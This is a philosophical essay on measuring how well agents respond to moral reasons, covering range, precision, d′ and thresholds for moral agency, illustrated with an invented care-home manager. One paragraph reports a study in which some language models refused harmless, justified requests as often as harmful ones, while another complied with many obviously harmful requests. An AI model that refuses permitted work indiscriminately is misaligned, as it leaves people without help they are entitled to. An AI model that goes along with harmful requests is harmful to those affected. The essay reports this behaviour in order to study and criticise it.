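The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It converts 50% to 0, the middle of the curve, and 84% to about 1, because about 84% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle. An agent that responds equally often whether or not the reason is present has a d′ of 0, however many hits it has.

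The figures in this table are invented.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning manager | 90% | 20% | 1.28 − (−0.84) | 2.12 |
| Soft-hearted manager | 95% | 70% | 1.64 − 0.52 | 1.12 |

The soft-hearted manager has more hits, largely because she excuses more people overall. If she became strict enough that her false-alarm rate was also 20%, but no better at telling real need from its absence, her d′ would still be 1.12 and her hit rate would fall to about 61%. The measure thus separates discernment from leniency, which a manager can change just by deciding to be tougher.

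A high d′ does not guarantee that most exemptions go to people who need them, because that also depends on how common real need is. If only 10 requests in 100 rest on real need, the discerning manager will grant about 9 of those and 18 of the other 90, so two thirds of her exemptions will go to people without the need they claim. This may still be a good policy if refusing a parent whose child is in hospital is much worse than giving someone an undeserved Friday off. Her d′ does not determine how lenient she should be, which is itself a moral question.

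Lazar reports a study with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali in which some language models discriminated poorly between cases. They tested whether models detect when a rule lacks authority or no longer applies. Starting from real cases on online forums, they generated requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, or that deserved an exception. They tried to ensure that helping would harm nobody, and they included control cases in which a model would clearly be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions. xAI's Grok was equally undiscriminating but erred towards helping, and it went along with many of the obviously harmful requests. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude distinguished the cases noticeably better.

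The GPT models would seem careful if we looked only at the control cases, and Grok would seem helpful if we looked only at the harmless requests. A model that refuses equally often in both sets has a d′ near 0 for distinguishing valid rules from defeated ones. Lazar attributes the result to how companies train their models after the initial stage of learning from text, rather than to an inability to do better. If that is right, the study shows more about how the models use their capacity than about its limits.

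The formula assumes that the strength of an agent's impressions follows a bell curve, with the same spread whether or not the reason is present. Someone also has to decide which cases really contain the reason. Because the formula treats a reason as either present or absent, it suits detecting reasons and defeaters better than judging weight.

### The killer and the pipe

An agent's responses to different reasons should also fit together. In developing their account, Fischer and Ravizza considered a weak form of responsiveness, which requires only one possible scenario in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. They rejected it as a basis for responsibility because of cases like that of a killer who would hold back only if his victim were smoking a particular pipe. He meets the requirement because he would treat the pipe as a sufficient reason to refrain,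 even though it is irrelevant to why he should not kill and he recognises none of the actual reasons not to.

*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives a milder version, in which a shoplifter would resist the urge to steal only if an angsty teenager were reading the novel *Ham on Rye* at the café next door. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. Requiring the agent to respond in more scenarios of this sort would not help. McKenna develops a point of Fischer and Ravizza's with the example of Edwina, who would refuse to help Edward only if he were wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic. Her pattern is just as perverse as if she responded to only one of these things.

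They solve this by requiring the kind of pattern missing in Eric, who objected to a $1,000 ticket but not to more expensive ones. They call this regular receptivity, and it is part of their threshold for responsibility. An agent must see why one reason is stronger than another and understand that if one reason is sufficient, a stronger one is too. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes the imaginary interview they propose to test for this. A third party asks the agent about actual and hypothetical situations, then judges whether the answers make sense together, given what the agent values and believes.

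The killer could perhaps satisfy the interviewer if he were convinced that everyone who smokes this pipe is a human being and everyone else is a disguised machine, because his answers would then fit together well. Fischer and Ravizza exclude him by adding that the pattern must be at least minimally grounded in reality, though this requirement still allows a lot of error.

Intelligibility also comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson describe Larry, who has little money to spare and thinks a Super Bowl ticket is too expensive at any price above $1,000, but not at $500. Unlike Eric, he is not obviously irrational, but given his finances, his view is harder to understand than that of someone who thinks $500 is too much as well. Similarly, a manager who thinks a child's operation justifies a night off, but a child's broken leg does not, ranks the reasons sensibly but has an odd view of how strong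 a reason must be to be sufficient.

One weakness of the interview as a test of precision is that the interviewer supplies the situations. A manager may correctly say that a colleague's bereavement would count against giving him the night shift, yet not think of it when she writes the rota. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* reviews studies which suggest that a person can be better at one of these abilities than the other. Autistic participants reasoned well about hypothetical situations that the researchers spelled out, but had more difficulty when they had to supply a missing part themselves. Good answers in an interview are therefore better evidence of how someone weighs reasons than of whether they will notice them.

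Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern only in the reasons an agent recognises, not in those she acts on. They hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a process that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. If so, a manager who can bring herself to act on a child's operation can also bring herself to act on unfairness, and any difference in what she does lies in how she uses the capacity. According to Todd and Tognazzini, commentators have widely criticised this claim, and Fischer has argued that the core of the theory can survive without it. The claim does seem too strong, because someone who is frightened of Chloe may find it easy to act on every reason except those that require telling Chloe something she does not want to hear. Precision in reactivity can vary from one reason to another, so a test should look for patterns in conduct as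 well as in judgement.

### Reasons that change direction

Particularists such as Dancy hold that the same kind of fact need not always count the same way, a view called holism about reasons. On this view, illness need not always count towards a night off, nor lying against one. Suppose Dan would enjoy working on Friday night. Ordinarily this is a reason to give him the shift. But if he would enjoy it because he likes frightening a resident who cannot complain, his enjoyment strengthens the case against giving it to him.

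Dancy thinks reasons for belief work the same way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if someone knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason for her to believe it is blue.

A reversal goes further than the defeat of a reason. Ben's lie takes away the force of the promise and leaves nothing in its place, whereas Dan's cruelty turns a point in his favour into a point against him. No sum of fixed weights can capture this. Let E be 1 if Dan would enjoy the shift and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if his enjoyment would come from cruelty and 0 if not. With invented weights, the contribution of his enjoyment to the case for giving him the shift might be:

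2E − 7EC

Innocent enjoyment then adds 2 to the case, and cruel enjoyment subtracts 5. Statisticians call a term such as EC an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the other. To test whether the manager is precise about enjoyment, we would have to vary enjoyment in both the innocent and the cruel settings. If we tested only innocent enjoyment, a manager who would indulge Dan would still get a perfect score.

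Generalists, who believe that morality rests on principles, can reply that the full reason was always innocent enjoyment, which counts in favour of an act wherever it occurs. Or they can build the exception into the principle, so that enjoyment counts in favour of an act unless it is enjoyment of someone else's suffering. The formula above is a small principle of this kind. It could hold in every case even though enjoyment sometimes counts for an act and sometimes against it, so holism alone does not refute generalism. Particularists answer that nobody could complete the list of exceptions, and that if we kept adding details to the description of the reason, we would end up describing the whole case.

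We can judge how the manager deals with Dan without settling this dispute, since both sides would agree that she goes wrong if his cruel pleasure helps him get the shift. As with range, they disagree about how far her record supports predictions about new cases. Reversals seem uncommon enough in everyday care home work for past cases to be a useful guide, but a test should still include some reversals.

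### What precision means when people disagree

There may not be exactly one "right weight" for a moral reason. Suppose the choice for Friday off is between Ben, to whom the manager made a valid promise, and Ana, whose child has a mild fever. Sensible people who know all the facts could disagree about who should get the day off. In such a case, it is unclear what would make the manager's judgement precise.

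The simplest standard is a single correct answer, which makes error easy to define. Both the mean squared error and d′ depend on having one. There may well be a correct answer about Ben and Ana even if nobody can prove what it is, but whoever scores the manager has to choose one. If that choice is contestable, her score partly measures how far she agrees with the scorer. Lazar found this problem in EgoNormia, a test of how well AI systems understand social norms in first-person video. The test relies heavily on multiple-choice questions, which presuppose right answers, and Lazar's group found a lot of ambiguity when they inspected the cases.

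Precision could also be measured against a band of permissible weights. Suppose that reasonable people would give the promise to Ben a weight anywhere from 3 to 6. A manager who gives it 5 makes no error, and one who gives it 8 is off by 2, the distance to the nearer edge of the band. Lazar's own standard is similar. It requires a response to be reasonable, meaning that its conclusion falls within a socially acceptable range and its reasoning is good. The standard draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that liberal democracies have to accommodate deep disagreement about morality.

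A band would let the manager settle every close call in favour of her friends, by giving a promise a weight of 6 if she made it to a friend and 3 if she made it to anyone else. Each decision would fall within the band, but over a year her friends would get far more Fridays off than anyone else, and no reasonable view about promises permits that. We could detect this only by comparing her decisions with one another.

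Internal coherence is a standard for making such comparisons. For Lazar, an agent's judgements are coherent if they make sense together when the cases differ in relevant ways. An agent can still revise its past judgements. Lazar treats an apparent contradiction as something to resolve, following Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their judgements to one another until they fit. A manager who decides in June that she has been undervaluing promises, and gives them more weight from then on, is still coherent, but one who changes her mind back and forth every week is not.

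Lazar and colleagues have scored language models on coherence, and Lazar thinks it matters most in unfamiliar situations, where nobody can check each answer in advance. A language model can easily justify either side of a question, so a good argument in one case is little evidence of what it will do in the next. But a coherent agent can still give reasons the wrong weight. The manager who always gives the troubles of temporary staff half the weight they deserve could be perfectly coherent.

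The table compares three managers who repeatedly have to choose between a valid promise and a child's mild fever. It assumes for the first standard that the promise should in fact take priority.

| Manager | Single correct answer | Permissible band | Internal coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always puts the promise first | Right every time | Within the band | Coherent |
| Switches from week to week for no reason | Right about half the time | Within the band | Incoherent |
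| Puts the promise first, and halves all needs of temporary staff | Right here, wrong where halving a need changes the outcome | Outside the band on temporary staff | Coherent |

If the fever outweighs the promise instead, the first manager is wrong every time, though her conduct hasn't changed. Her results under the other two standards stay the same. Combining band and coherence would count against the second and third managers but not the first, which seems right when the choice between promise and fever is close.

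The combination still needs an account of where the band ends. If "socially acceptable" means whatever most people accept, then the third manager would fall within the band in a society that cared little about temporary workers. Lazar also requires good reasoning, which helps because the manager would have to explain why a temporary worker's child matters less, and it is hard to think of a good explanation. But people with different values may also disagree about what counts as a good explanation, so the edges of the band will be open to dispute.

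Comparisons that hold throughout the band avoid much of this trouble. People who disagree about whether a mild fever outweighs a promise can agree that pneumonia is a stronger reason than a fever, that a promise weakens once Ben releases the manager from it, and that the colour of Ana's coat is irrelevant. We can check whether the manager's judgements shift in the right direction, or stay the same, when these facts change. We cannot learn from these checks whether she gives promises slightly too much weight in general, but the people marking her would disagree about that too.

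## Combining range and precision into a degree

A care home choosing between two applicants for manager may want to know which is more responsive to moral reasons overall. Suppose a test scores each applicant from 0 to 1 for range and precision. Applicant A scores 0.9 for range and 0.4 for precision, so she responds to nearly every kind of moral reason, but crudely. Applicant B scores 0.5 for range and 0.8 for precision, so she misses half the kinds but handles the rest well. Which applicant is more responsive overall depends on how we combine the two scores.

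### Four rules for a single score

| Rule | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.65 | (0.5 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.65 | Neither |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | B |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Average weighted 70:30 towards range | 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75 | 0.35 + 0.24 = 0.59 | A |

If we average range and precision, we assume that a gain in one always makes up for an equal loss in the other. An applicant who reacted to every kind of reason, but at random, would have a range of 1 and a precision of 0, for an average of 0.5. She would score higher than someone with 0.45 on both, which seems wrong, because random reactions are hardly responses to reasons at all.

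Multiplying range by precision gives a degree of zero when either is zero. The product can also be read as an applicant's average quality of response across all kinds of moral reason. Suppose there are ten equally important kinds, and precision is the quality of her response to each kind within her range. A scores 0.4 on nine kinds, for an average of 0.36 across all ten, and B scores 0.8 on five, for an average of 0.4. This reading requires that a missed kind scores 0 and that a crude response never scores less than 0. The second condition is doubtful, because a manager who puts Dan on nights until Christmas for one lie may do more harm than a manager who never noticed the lie.

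Taking the minimum assumes that strength on one axis cannot make up for weakness on the other. This suits work in which weakness on either axis would ruin the result, but it ignores real improvements on the stronger axis. If A learned to respond to the few kinds of reason she now misses, her score would still be 0.4.

A weighted average requires a decision about how much range makes up for a given loss of precision. With weights of 70:30 in favour of range, an extra 0.3 of range makes up for a loss of 0.7 of precision. The plain average produces a tie, so A leads as soon as range gets more than half the weight. The home might have good reason to favour range if its problems are varied and a deputy checks the manager's decisions. Precision would matter more in a home where the same few problems come up every week. But these are facts about the job, and they would not make either applicant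 more responsive to moral reasons.

The scores also depend on how the tester measures precision. Suppose A's typical error is 0.6 and B's is 0.2, and the tester subtracted these from 1. A colleague who prefers squared errors would subtract 0.36 and 0.04 instead, giving precision scores of 0.64 for A and 0.96 for B. B is still more precise, and neither applicant has changed, but A now scores higher on the average (0.77 against 0.73), the product (0.58 against 0.48) and the minimum (0.64 against 0.5). Unless one way of scoring errors is privileged, it is hard to see how any of these rules could be used to tell which applicant is really more responsive.

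Some comparisons hold on any scale. An applicant with A's range and B's precision is at least as good as each of them on both axes and better on one, so she is more responsive than either. Such comparisons give a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of agents and leaves others, such as A and B, unranked. Leaving A and B unranked does not mean that they are equal. If they were exactly equal, raising A's range from 0.9 to 0.91 would put her ahead, but someone who could not rank them before would probably still be unable to. A partial ordering may therefore be all we can justify in general. The home can still choose between A and B based on what it needs from a manager.

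### Distance to the nearest response

Philosophers who write about degrees of responsibility face a similar problem, although most do not start from a pair of scores. One case is enough to compare their accounts. Ruth manages the home, and on Friday afternoon only Ana and Dan can take the night shift. Ana's child is ill, and Dan owes the home a night because he invented a funeral to get out of his last one. Ruth knows all this, but she gives the shift to Ana because she would have to ring Dan, and severe anxiety makes confronting people extremely hard for her. Now suppose Paul had been in charge instead. He knows the same facts and also gives the shift to Ana, because he is watching a football match and does not feel like ringing Dan.

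Coates and Swenson grade reactivity by the distance to the nearest possible situation in which the same process leads the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. "Nearest" means most similar overall, as in David Lewis's 1973 account of statements about what would have happened. Counting differences is not enough to find the nearest situation. If a climber slips and a brief failure of gravity lifts him to the summit, his day may share a great many facts with an ordinary successful climb. The ordinary climb is still more similar overall to one that ends in a fatal fall, because we normally hold the laws of gravity fixed when we judge similarity.

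Ruth might ring Dan only if Ana's child were rushed to hospital, whereas Paul might ring if the first half were dull. Paul is therefore more reactive, and on this account more responsible for what he does to Ana. Coates and Swenson also use the distance to define difficulty, so ringing Dan is harder for Ruth because the situations in which she does so are less like the actual one.

This measure of reactivity leaves out both range and precision. A manager who readily acts on promises but never on need can get the same score as one who readily acts on both, because only the nearest response counts. The score also doesn't depend on whether the response is in proportion to the reason.

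In another of Coates and Swenson's cases, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store, and either would have held back if they had known about the security cameras. The two seem about equally reactive to reasons, so Coates and Swenson turn to receptivity, where their account has counterparts of range and precision, to explain why Alexandra seems less responsible. They suggest that teenagers are sensitive to fewer reasons than adults and process them less intelligibly. They accept that a full account would also mention teenagers' weaker impulse control, which is a matter of reactivity.

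The account offers no rule for combining receptivity with reactivity. Suppose Marcia, the depressed friend who missed the airport pick-up, sees her reasons clearly but can barely act on them, while Alexandra sees fewer reasons but acts easily on those she sees. The account does not settle which of them is more responsive, which is the same kind of gap as in the comparison of A and B.

### What the reasons contributed

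A distance can be large even when nothing is wrong with the agent. Suppose Ruth gives Ana the night off because the child is having major surgery. Only something extraordinary, such as a fire at the home, would be a sufficient reason to call Ana in. Ruth would act on that reason at once, but she would count as barely reactive because the fire is such a remote possibility. Kaiserman (2023), in *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility*, makes a similar objection about people who love cake. They may be far from any situation in which they choose to refuse a slice, but that does not show they are less able to refuse it.

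Kaiserman's remedy is to divide one distance by another. For responsiveness to reasons, the ratio would be:

distance to the nearest sufficient reason to do otherwise ÷ distance to the nearest such reason that the agent acts on

If the fire is at a distance of 10 and Ruth would act on it, she scores 10 ÷ 10 = 1. If fires were common and the distance were only 2, she would still score 1. (Kaiserman's wording inverts the ratio, but the result is meant to run from 1 down towards 0, which requires the order used here.) The ratio works less well for the Friday on which Ana's child is merely ill. Ruth and Paul already have a sufficient reason to ring Dan, so the numerator is 0 and both score 0, however close they came to ringing him.

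Kaiserman has a more general objection to measuring responsibility by what would have happened. In one example, a neuroscientist stands ready to make Alan eat a slice of cake. Like the device in the manager's head, she makes any refusal a far more remote possibility, but she does not affect his responsibility as long as she does nothing. Coates and Swenson can answer this because they disregard anything causally isolated from the action. Kaiserman then replaces the neuroscientist with a compulsive disorder in Alan himself, which lies dormant unless he badly wants to refuse. We can disregard the disorder too, since it did not help cause what he did, but we are then relying heavily on facts about what actually caused the action. Kaiserman proposes to build the whole account on those facts.

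According to this contribution account, causation is all-or-nothing, but causes can contribute to different extents, as co-authors of a book can. An agent is responsible for an action to the extent that reasons for it, and the absence of reasons against it, contributed to causing it. The point about absences comes from Carolina Sartorio. Suppose Alan and Betty both eat cake because they want some. Alan would have stopped for a very strong reason, such as poison in the cake, but Betty would not, because she cannot integrate her reasons about food with the rest of her reasons. The absence of poison therefore helped cause Alan's action but not Betty's, so Alan is more responsible.

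Paul gives Ana the shift because he wants to see the match, which he considers a reason, and because there is no more serious news about her child. He is fully or almost fully responsible. Ruth's responsibility depends on how her anxiety affected her choice. If she chose Ana to avoid an unpleasant conversation, she also acted for a reason, much as some addicts take drugs to relieve withdrawal. If the anxiety partly bypassed her reasons, she is only partly responsible.

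By the same reasoning, a person can deserve less credit for doing well. Kaiserman describes a child who resists one marshmallow now to get two later, but who would have given in if the time of day or the colour of the marshmallow had been different, or if there had been distractions. The child did what there was most reason to do, but was only partly sensitive to the reasons for doing it.

The contribution account captures some of an agent's range, because which absences help to cause her action depends on which reasons would have stopped her. But it covers only the reasons that bear on that action, and it leaves out precision. Kaiserman allows that people can be fully sensitive to reasons while ignoring stronger reasons against what they do, and thinks the relevant reasons probably depend on the agent's own values and evidence. A manager who gives the troubles of temporary staff half their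 proper weight could therefore be fully responsible for her rota. This is reasonable for a theory of responsibility, but it means we cannot use her degree of responsibility to judge how accurately she weighs moral reasons.

### Difficulty, sacrifice and the quality of reasons

In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, Nelkin (2016) argues that praise and blame depend partly on how difficult an action is and how much it requires the agent to sacrifice. Nelkin holds that even fine-grained measures of reasons-responsiveness, such as the one Coates and Swenson propose, do not capture difficulty.

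A change to the rota case supports this view. Suppose Paul cares so little about Ana's child that he too would ring Dan only if the child were rushed to hospital. The nearest situation in which he makes the call may be as remote as Ruth's, although ringing Dan would be easy for him. If distance were all that mattered, his indifference would reduce his blame as much as her anxiety reduces hers, but most people would say his indifference makes him more to blame.

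Hartford (2022), in *Difficulty & quality of will*, explains such judgements by what a failure reveals about the agent's concern for other people. A woman who misses a friend's piano recital because of a snowstorm may still care enough about her friend. If she misses it on a mild evening because she finds supporting her friends a drag, the real effort it would have taken to go does not excuse her, since going is hard for her only because she does not care. On this view, Ruth's anxiety reduces her blame to the extent that her decision is compatible with adequate concern for Ana.

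The concern we can expect from someone also depends on their relationship to us, so having to make a large sacrifice does not always excuse them. Hartford discusses the film *Force Majeure*, in which Tomas runs from an avalanche and leaves his wife and children behind. His wife could reasonably resent him for this, but she could not reasonably resent a waiter who ran. Similarly, a manager may have to put up with unpleasant phone calls, but nobody could demand that of a visitor.

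*On Being Difficult* (Von Kriegstein 2019) criticises Gwen Bradford's view that difficulty is a matter of how much intense effort someone expends. In one of Von Kriegstein's cases, which Hartford discusses, a dying boy asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in her softball game. The father's task takes a great deal of effort, while the mother's takes no more than she would make anyway, but she may fail however much she wants to succeed. If both fail, the mother has a far better excuse than the father. Ringing Dan takes no such skill, so Ruth can appeal only to the effort and distress involved.

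Range and precision describe what an agent can do across many situations, so neither includes difficulty, which is the effort or sacrifice that one action requires on one occasion. But a lasting source of difficulty can also lower precision. Ruth's anxiety lowers her precision in reactivity because her decisions stop following the reasons whenever acting on them would require a confrontation.

Some philosophers think that degrees of responsibility depend on the quality of the reasons for which people act, as well as on difficulty. Suppose Paul gives Ana the shift one Friday so that he can watch football, and on another Friday to punish her for reporting that a colleague had hit a resident. Ringing Dan would have been equally easy each time, but Paul seems more to blame the second time because his reason was much worse.

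The quality of someone's reasons reflects part of their precision. A manager who acts out of spite, for example, treats a colleague's suffering as a reason for a decision when it is a reason against it. But the quality of their reasons reflects precision only in the decision at hand, and it doesn't reflect range. A manager could act for excellent reasons every Friday and still miss most of what matters in the home.

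### Weighting endless possible situations

When we measure responsiveness by what an agent would do in other situations, we have to decide how much each situation counts. Kaiserman distinguishes measuring how close the nearest suitable response is, as Coates and Swenson do, from measuring the proportion of relevant situations in which the agent responds. Range and precision scores are usually proportions or averages, so they mostly fit the second approach.

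There is no natural way to calculate such a proportion. Suppose Ruth would spare a parent whose child is in hospital, but not one whose child is ill at home. There are infinitely many situations of each kind, because the child's age and temperature, the date and the weather can all vary. If we alternate hospital and home cases, the proportion in which Ruth responds approaches a half. If we list two home cases after each hospital case, it approaches a third. Both lists can include every case, so we cannot tell which figure is correct by counting alone.

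We therefore need weights. Let r(s) be 1 if the agent responds properly in situation s and 0 if she does not, and let w(s) be the weight of that situation. Her degree of responsiveness is then:

Σ w(s) r(s) ÷ Σ w(s)

The symbol Σ means that we add up the values for all the situations, and the weights must have a finite total. Distances raise the same problem, because we have to decide whether it would be a larger change if Ruth had slept well or if she had heard worse news about the child. Coates and Swenson admit that they have no complete account of similarity and that what counts as a minor difference depends on context. They reply that similarity is intuitive and that we already rely on it whenever we say what would have happened. This reply is fair when the difference is large, as it is between Ruth and Paul in the original case, but it helps much less with close cases and doesn't help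 us assign a score of 0.4.

One option is to weight situations by how often they occur. If 95 of every 100 illnesses among staff members' children keep the child at home and 5 lead to hospital, Ruth scores 0.05. This score is useful to Ana, who wants to know what to expect. But it would rise if Ruth moved to a home where staff members' children had more serious illnesses, though she would be no more responsive than before. Kaiserman makes a related point about distances. If Becky has poisoned Alan's cake and comes close to telling him, his refusing the cake becomes a much closer possibility, but he is no better at resisting temptation.

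We could instead weight situations by what is at stake. If each hospital case matters 20 times as much as each home case, the 5 hospital cases have a total weight of 100 and the home cases have 95, so Ruth's score rises from 0.05 to 100 ÷ 195, or about 0.51. But the figure of 20 depends on the weights of different moral reasons, which are disputed.

Another way is to vary only one thing. Michael Moore, whose book *Mechanical Choices* is the subject of Kaiserman's paper, measures how strongly someone would have to want to act differently before choosing to do so. Similarly, we could make the child's illness gradually worse and record the mildest illness for which each manager would ring Dan. We would no longer have to compare situations that differ in many respects, and Becky's near-confession would not affect the score. But we would get a separate threshold for every kind of reason, and we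 would still have to combine them.

Kaiserman's contribution account seems to avoid relying on possible situations, because it concerns the actual causes of an action. But we still have to work out how much each cause contributed. Kaiserman acknowledges open questions about which circumstances to take as given and when a factor is a cause rather than a background condition. Kaiserman has also tried to explain contribution in terms of probability. If that approach is right, we may have to weight possibilities after all.

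The best way to compare agents is probably to give them all the same set of situations, state the weights, and treat the scores as relative to that set. As with range, the weights don't affect the ranking if one agent responds properly in every situation where another does, and in others too. If each agent does better in some situations, we can check whether the ranking changes across all the weightings that seem reasonable. If it does, the two agents are unranked, like A and B.

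### Capacity, blame and praise

An agent can have a low capacity to respond to moral reasons without a matching reduction in blame. Coates and Swenson describe a racist who has repeatedly chosen to dwell on hateful thoughts about people of other races, and has gradually become less able to recognise certain moral reasons to respect them. Her receptivity to those reasons is now low, but it was high when she made those choices, so Coates and Swenson do not think her responsibility is substantially reduced. They compare her to someone who ties himself to a chair to get out of an obligation.

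Blame may also depend on how a person came to have an incapacity and whether they had a fair opportunity to do better. Coates and Swenson hold that a racist in the American South before the Civil War, whose culture made him less aware of the reasons for treating everyone equally, is still to blame, but somewhat less than a racist today. A profile describes what a person can respond to now, so a woman who damaged her own receptivity and a man whose upbringing limited his could have the same profile and deserve different amounts of blame.

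People who are equally responsible can also deserve different amounts of blame. Kaiserman compares an addict who takes drugs because he will otherwise come to harm with one who takes them just to feel good. Both may be equally responsible and act wrongly, but what the first does is less wrong, so he deserves less blame.

Praise does not simply increase with effort either. Douglas (2014) discusses a puzzle in which Nigel and Janette both seem to deserve a high degree of praise, although Nigel's good act took extreme effort and Janette's took none. Nelkin considers the explanation that difficulty only makes it easier to see how much someone cares, so a person who acts with the same concern when it is easy would deserve equal praise. Miller argues in *Attributionism and Degrees of Praiseworthiness* that two people with identical attitudes can deserve different amounts of praise because one of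 them made more effort or a greater sacrifice.

The difference between capacity and blame matters in practice for the care home. In the original case, Ruth is less to blame than Paul for what happened to Ana on Friday night. But until Ruth's anxiety improves, staff who need her to stand up to a colleague may be worse off with her in charge than with Paul, who might do the job properly if somebody took away the television.

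## How much responsiveness is enough for moral agency

Ruth is less to blame than Paul for putting Ana on the night shift, but both are open to blame. If the care home's cat had put Ana's name on the rota by walking across the keyboard, the cat would not be open to blame at all. So although responsiveness comes in degrees, there seems to be an adequacy threshold, a level at or above which an agent counts as a moral agent of a given kind. Philosophers disagree about where the threshold lies, partly because they want it for different purposes.

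### Why a graded capacity needs a threshold

Blame comes in degrees, but much else that depends on moral agency does not. Ben either had a duty not to lie to the manager about his sister's wedding or did not. The duty can be more or less weighty, but he cannot partly have it. Similarly, Semler argues that an action can be partly right, because it is right in some ways and wrong in others, but that it makes no sense to call someone partly the proper subject of such a judgement.

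John Rawls met a related problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People differ in their capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good, yet Rawls wanted everyone who has these capacities to a minimum degree to have the same basic rights. He appealed to what he called a range property, such as being inside a circle. For a circle of radius 1 around the point (0, 0), a point is inside if

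x² + y² < 1

The value of x² + y² is 0 at the centre of the unit circle and 0.98 at (0.7, 0.7), so both points are equally inside the circle although their coordinates differ. At (0.8, 0.7) the value is 1.13, so that point is outside.

In Rawls's term "range property", "range" means the span of values that a quantity can take and is unrelated to the range axis. Any graded capacity, including an agent's precision, can underlie a range property.

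Critics such as Richard Arneson and Ian Carter object that Rawls merely assumes that differences inside the circle are irrelevant. The point (0.7, 0.7) is far closer to the excluded point (0.8, 0.7) than to the centre. If a sense of justice entitles people to rights, it is unclear why falling slightly below the minimum should remove that entitlement when having much more than the minimum adds nothing to it.

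For moral agency, we can accept part of this objection. Differences above the threshold may affect how much blame someone deserves without affecting whether blame applies to them. According to Coates and Swenson, Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as purely a matter of passing a threshold, and allow degrees only in blameworthiness. Coates and Swenson's own view also needs a threshold, but they think people above it can be more or less responsible.

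For duties and standing, Carter has suggested that respect sometimes requires us to stop assessing people's moral capacities once they have reached the minimum. This is plausible at the care home, where staff would find it demeaning if the manager graded their capacities before deciding how seriously to take their promises, even if her grades were correct.

### Weak, strong and moderate responsiveness

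Fischer and Ravizza considered three levels for the threshold. The table shows, for each level, when an agent must recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and when it must act on one.

| Level | Recognising reasons | Acting on them |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | In at least one possible scenario | In that same scenario |
| Moderate | In an understandable pattern that includes some moral reasons | In at least one possible scenario |
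| Strong | Whenever there is sufficient reason to do otherwise | Whenever there is sufficient reason to do otherwise |

Weak responsiveness is too low a threshold for moral agency, since it would let in the killer who would hold back only for a particular pipe. Strong responsiveness requires people to do what they have sufficient reason to do. Paul knew he had sufficient reason to ring Dan on Friday but watched the football instead, so he was not strongly responsive. Neither is anyone else who knowingly does wrong, so requiring strong responsiveness would excuse the people we have most reason to blame.

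Fischer and Ravizza therefore settle on moderate responsiveness, which combines regular receptivity with weak reactivity. They deliberately require more receptivity than reactivity, because someone who recognises reasons only sporadically does not understand what others are asking of her, while someone who recognises them all but ignores most of them is an ordinary wrongdoer. If the threshold required Paul to ring Dan on at least nine in ten such Fridays, he could escape blame by becoming more selfish, since he would then ring less often and could fall below the threshold.

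They require that some of the reasons an agent recognises be moral, because someone who recognised only reasons of profit and safety could still recognise those reasons in a perfectly regular pattern. Such a person would understand a threat of dismissal but not a complaint about unfairness. But "some" is a very modest demand. If it is taken literally, an agent that recognises promises and no other kind of moral reason would meet it.

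### The man who would leave only for a fire

In 2000 the philosopher Alfred Mele objected that weak reactivity is too low a standard. He imagined a man with agoraphobia so severe that he has stayed indoors for years. The man sees good reasons to go out, such as his daughter's wedding, but he would leave only if his house were on fire. He recognises reasons in a sensible pattern and would act on one if there were a fire, so he is moderately responsive. Yet it seems harsh to hold him responsible for missing the wedding.

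Fischer and Ravizza can accept that the man is responsible. If reactivity is "all of a piece", as they claim, then the fact that he would leave for a fire shows that he can also leave for a wedding. This claim is no more convincing here than it was for the manager who can act on every reason except those that require confronting Chloe. Coates and Swenson's account allows a softer reply. The man would pass the threshold but be responsible only to a low degree, because the fire is a remote possibility.

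Another reply is that the fire would trigger a different process, such as blind panic. If so, the fire case is no evidence about the deliberation that kept him at home, which might not be reactive at all. But, as with Marcia, the answer depends on how we describe the process.

McKenna proposes raising the threshold so that an agent must react in more than one scenario, though not in as broad a pattern as receptivity requires. Coates and Swenson find this plausible but do not commit to it. The variety of scenarios seems more important than their number, because a man who would leave for a fire, a flood or a gas leak shows little more responsiveness than one who would leave only for a fire. It would be better to require reactions to several kinds of reason, at least one of them moral.

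Even then, the case would mostly concern what the man is responsible for. He may keep his word on the telephone, apologise when he has been rude and give money to people in need. His incapacity covers one kind of action, leaving the house, so it would be strange to conclude that he is not a moral agent. We have to look at many kinds of action before deciding whether someone falls below the threshold for moral agency.

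### What makes blame fair

We still need a reason to set the threshold at one level rather than another. R. Jay Wallace, in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), appeals to fairness. He argues that blaming people means holding them to a demand, and that this is unfair if they lack the power to grasp and apply moral reasons or the power to control their conduct accordingly. These are general powers, which people keep when they are tired or distracted, just as a fluent Spanish speaker still knows Spanish while asleep.

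David Brink and Dana Nelkin (2013) develop a similar idea, that people are responsible for wrongdoing if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. A fair opportunity requires both a situation free from certain kinds of interference and normative competence, which has a cognitive part (recognising reasons) and a volitional part (conforming to them). Kanav, who stole a dog under coercion, has the competence but not the fair opportunity, and only competence bears on whether he is a moral agent. Since Brink and Nelkin require adequate competence of both kinds, they can excuse the agoraphobic man, whose volitional competence is badly impaired whenever he has to go outside.

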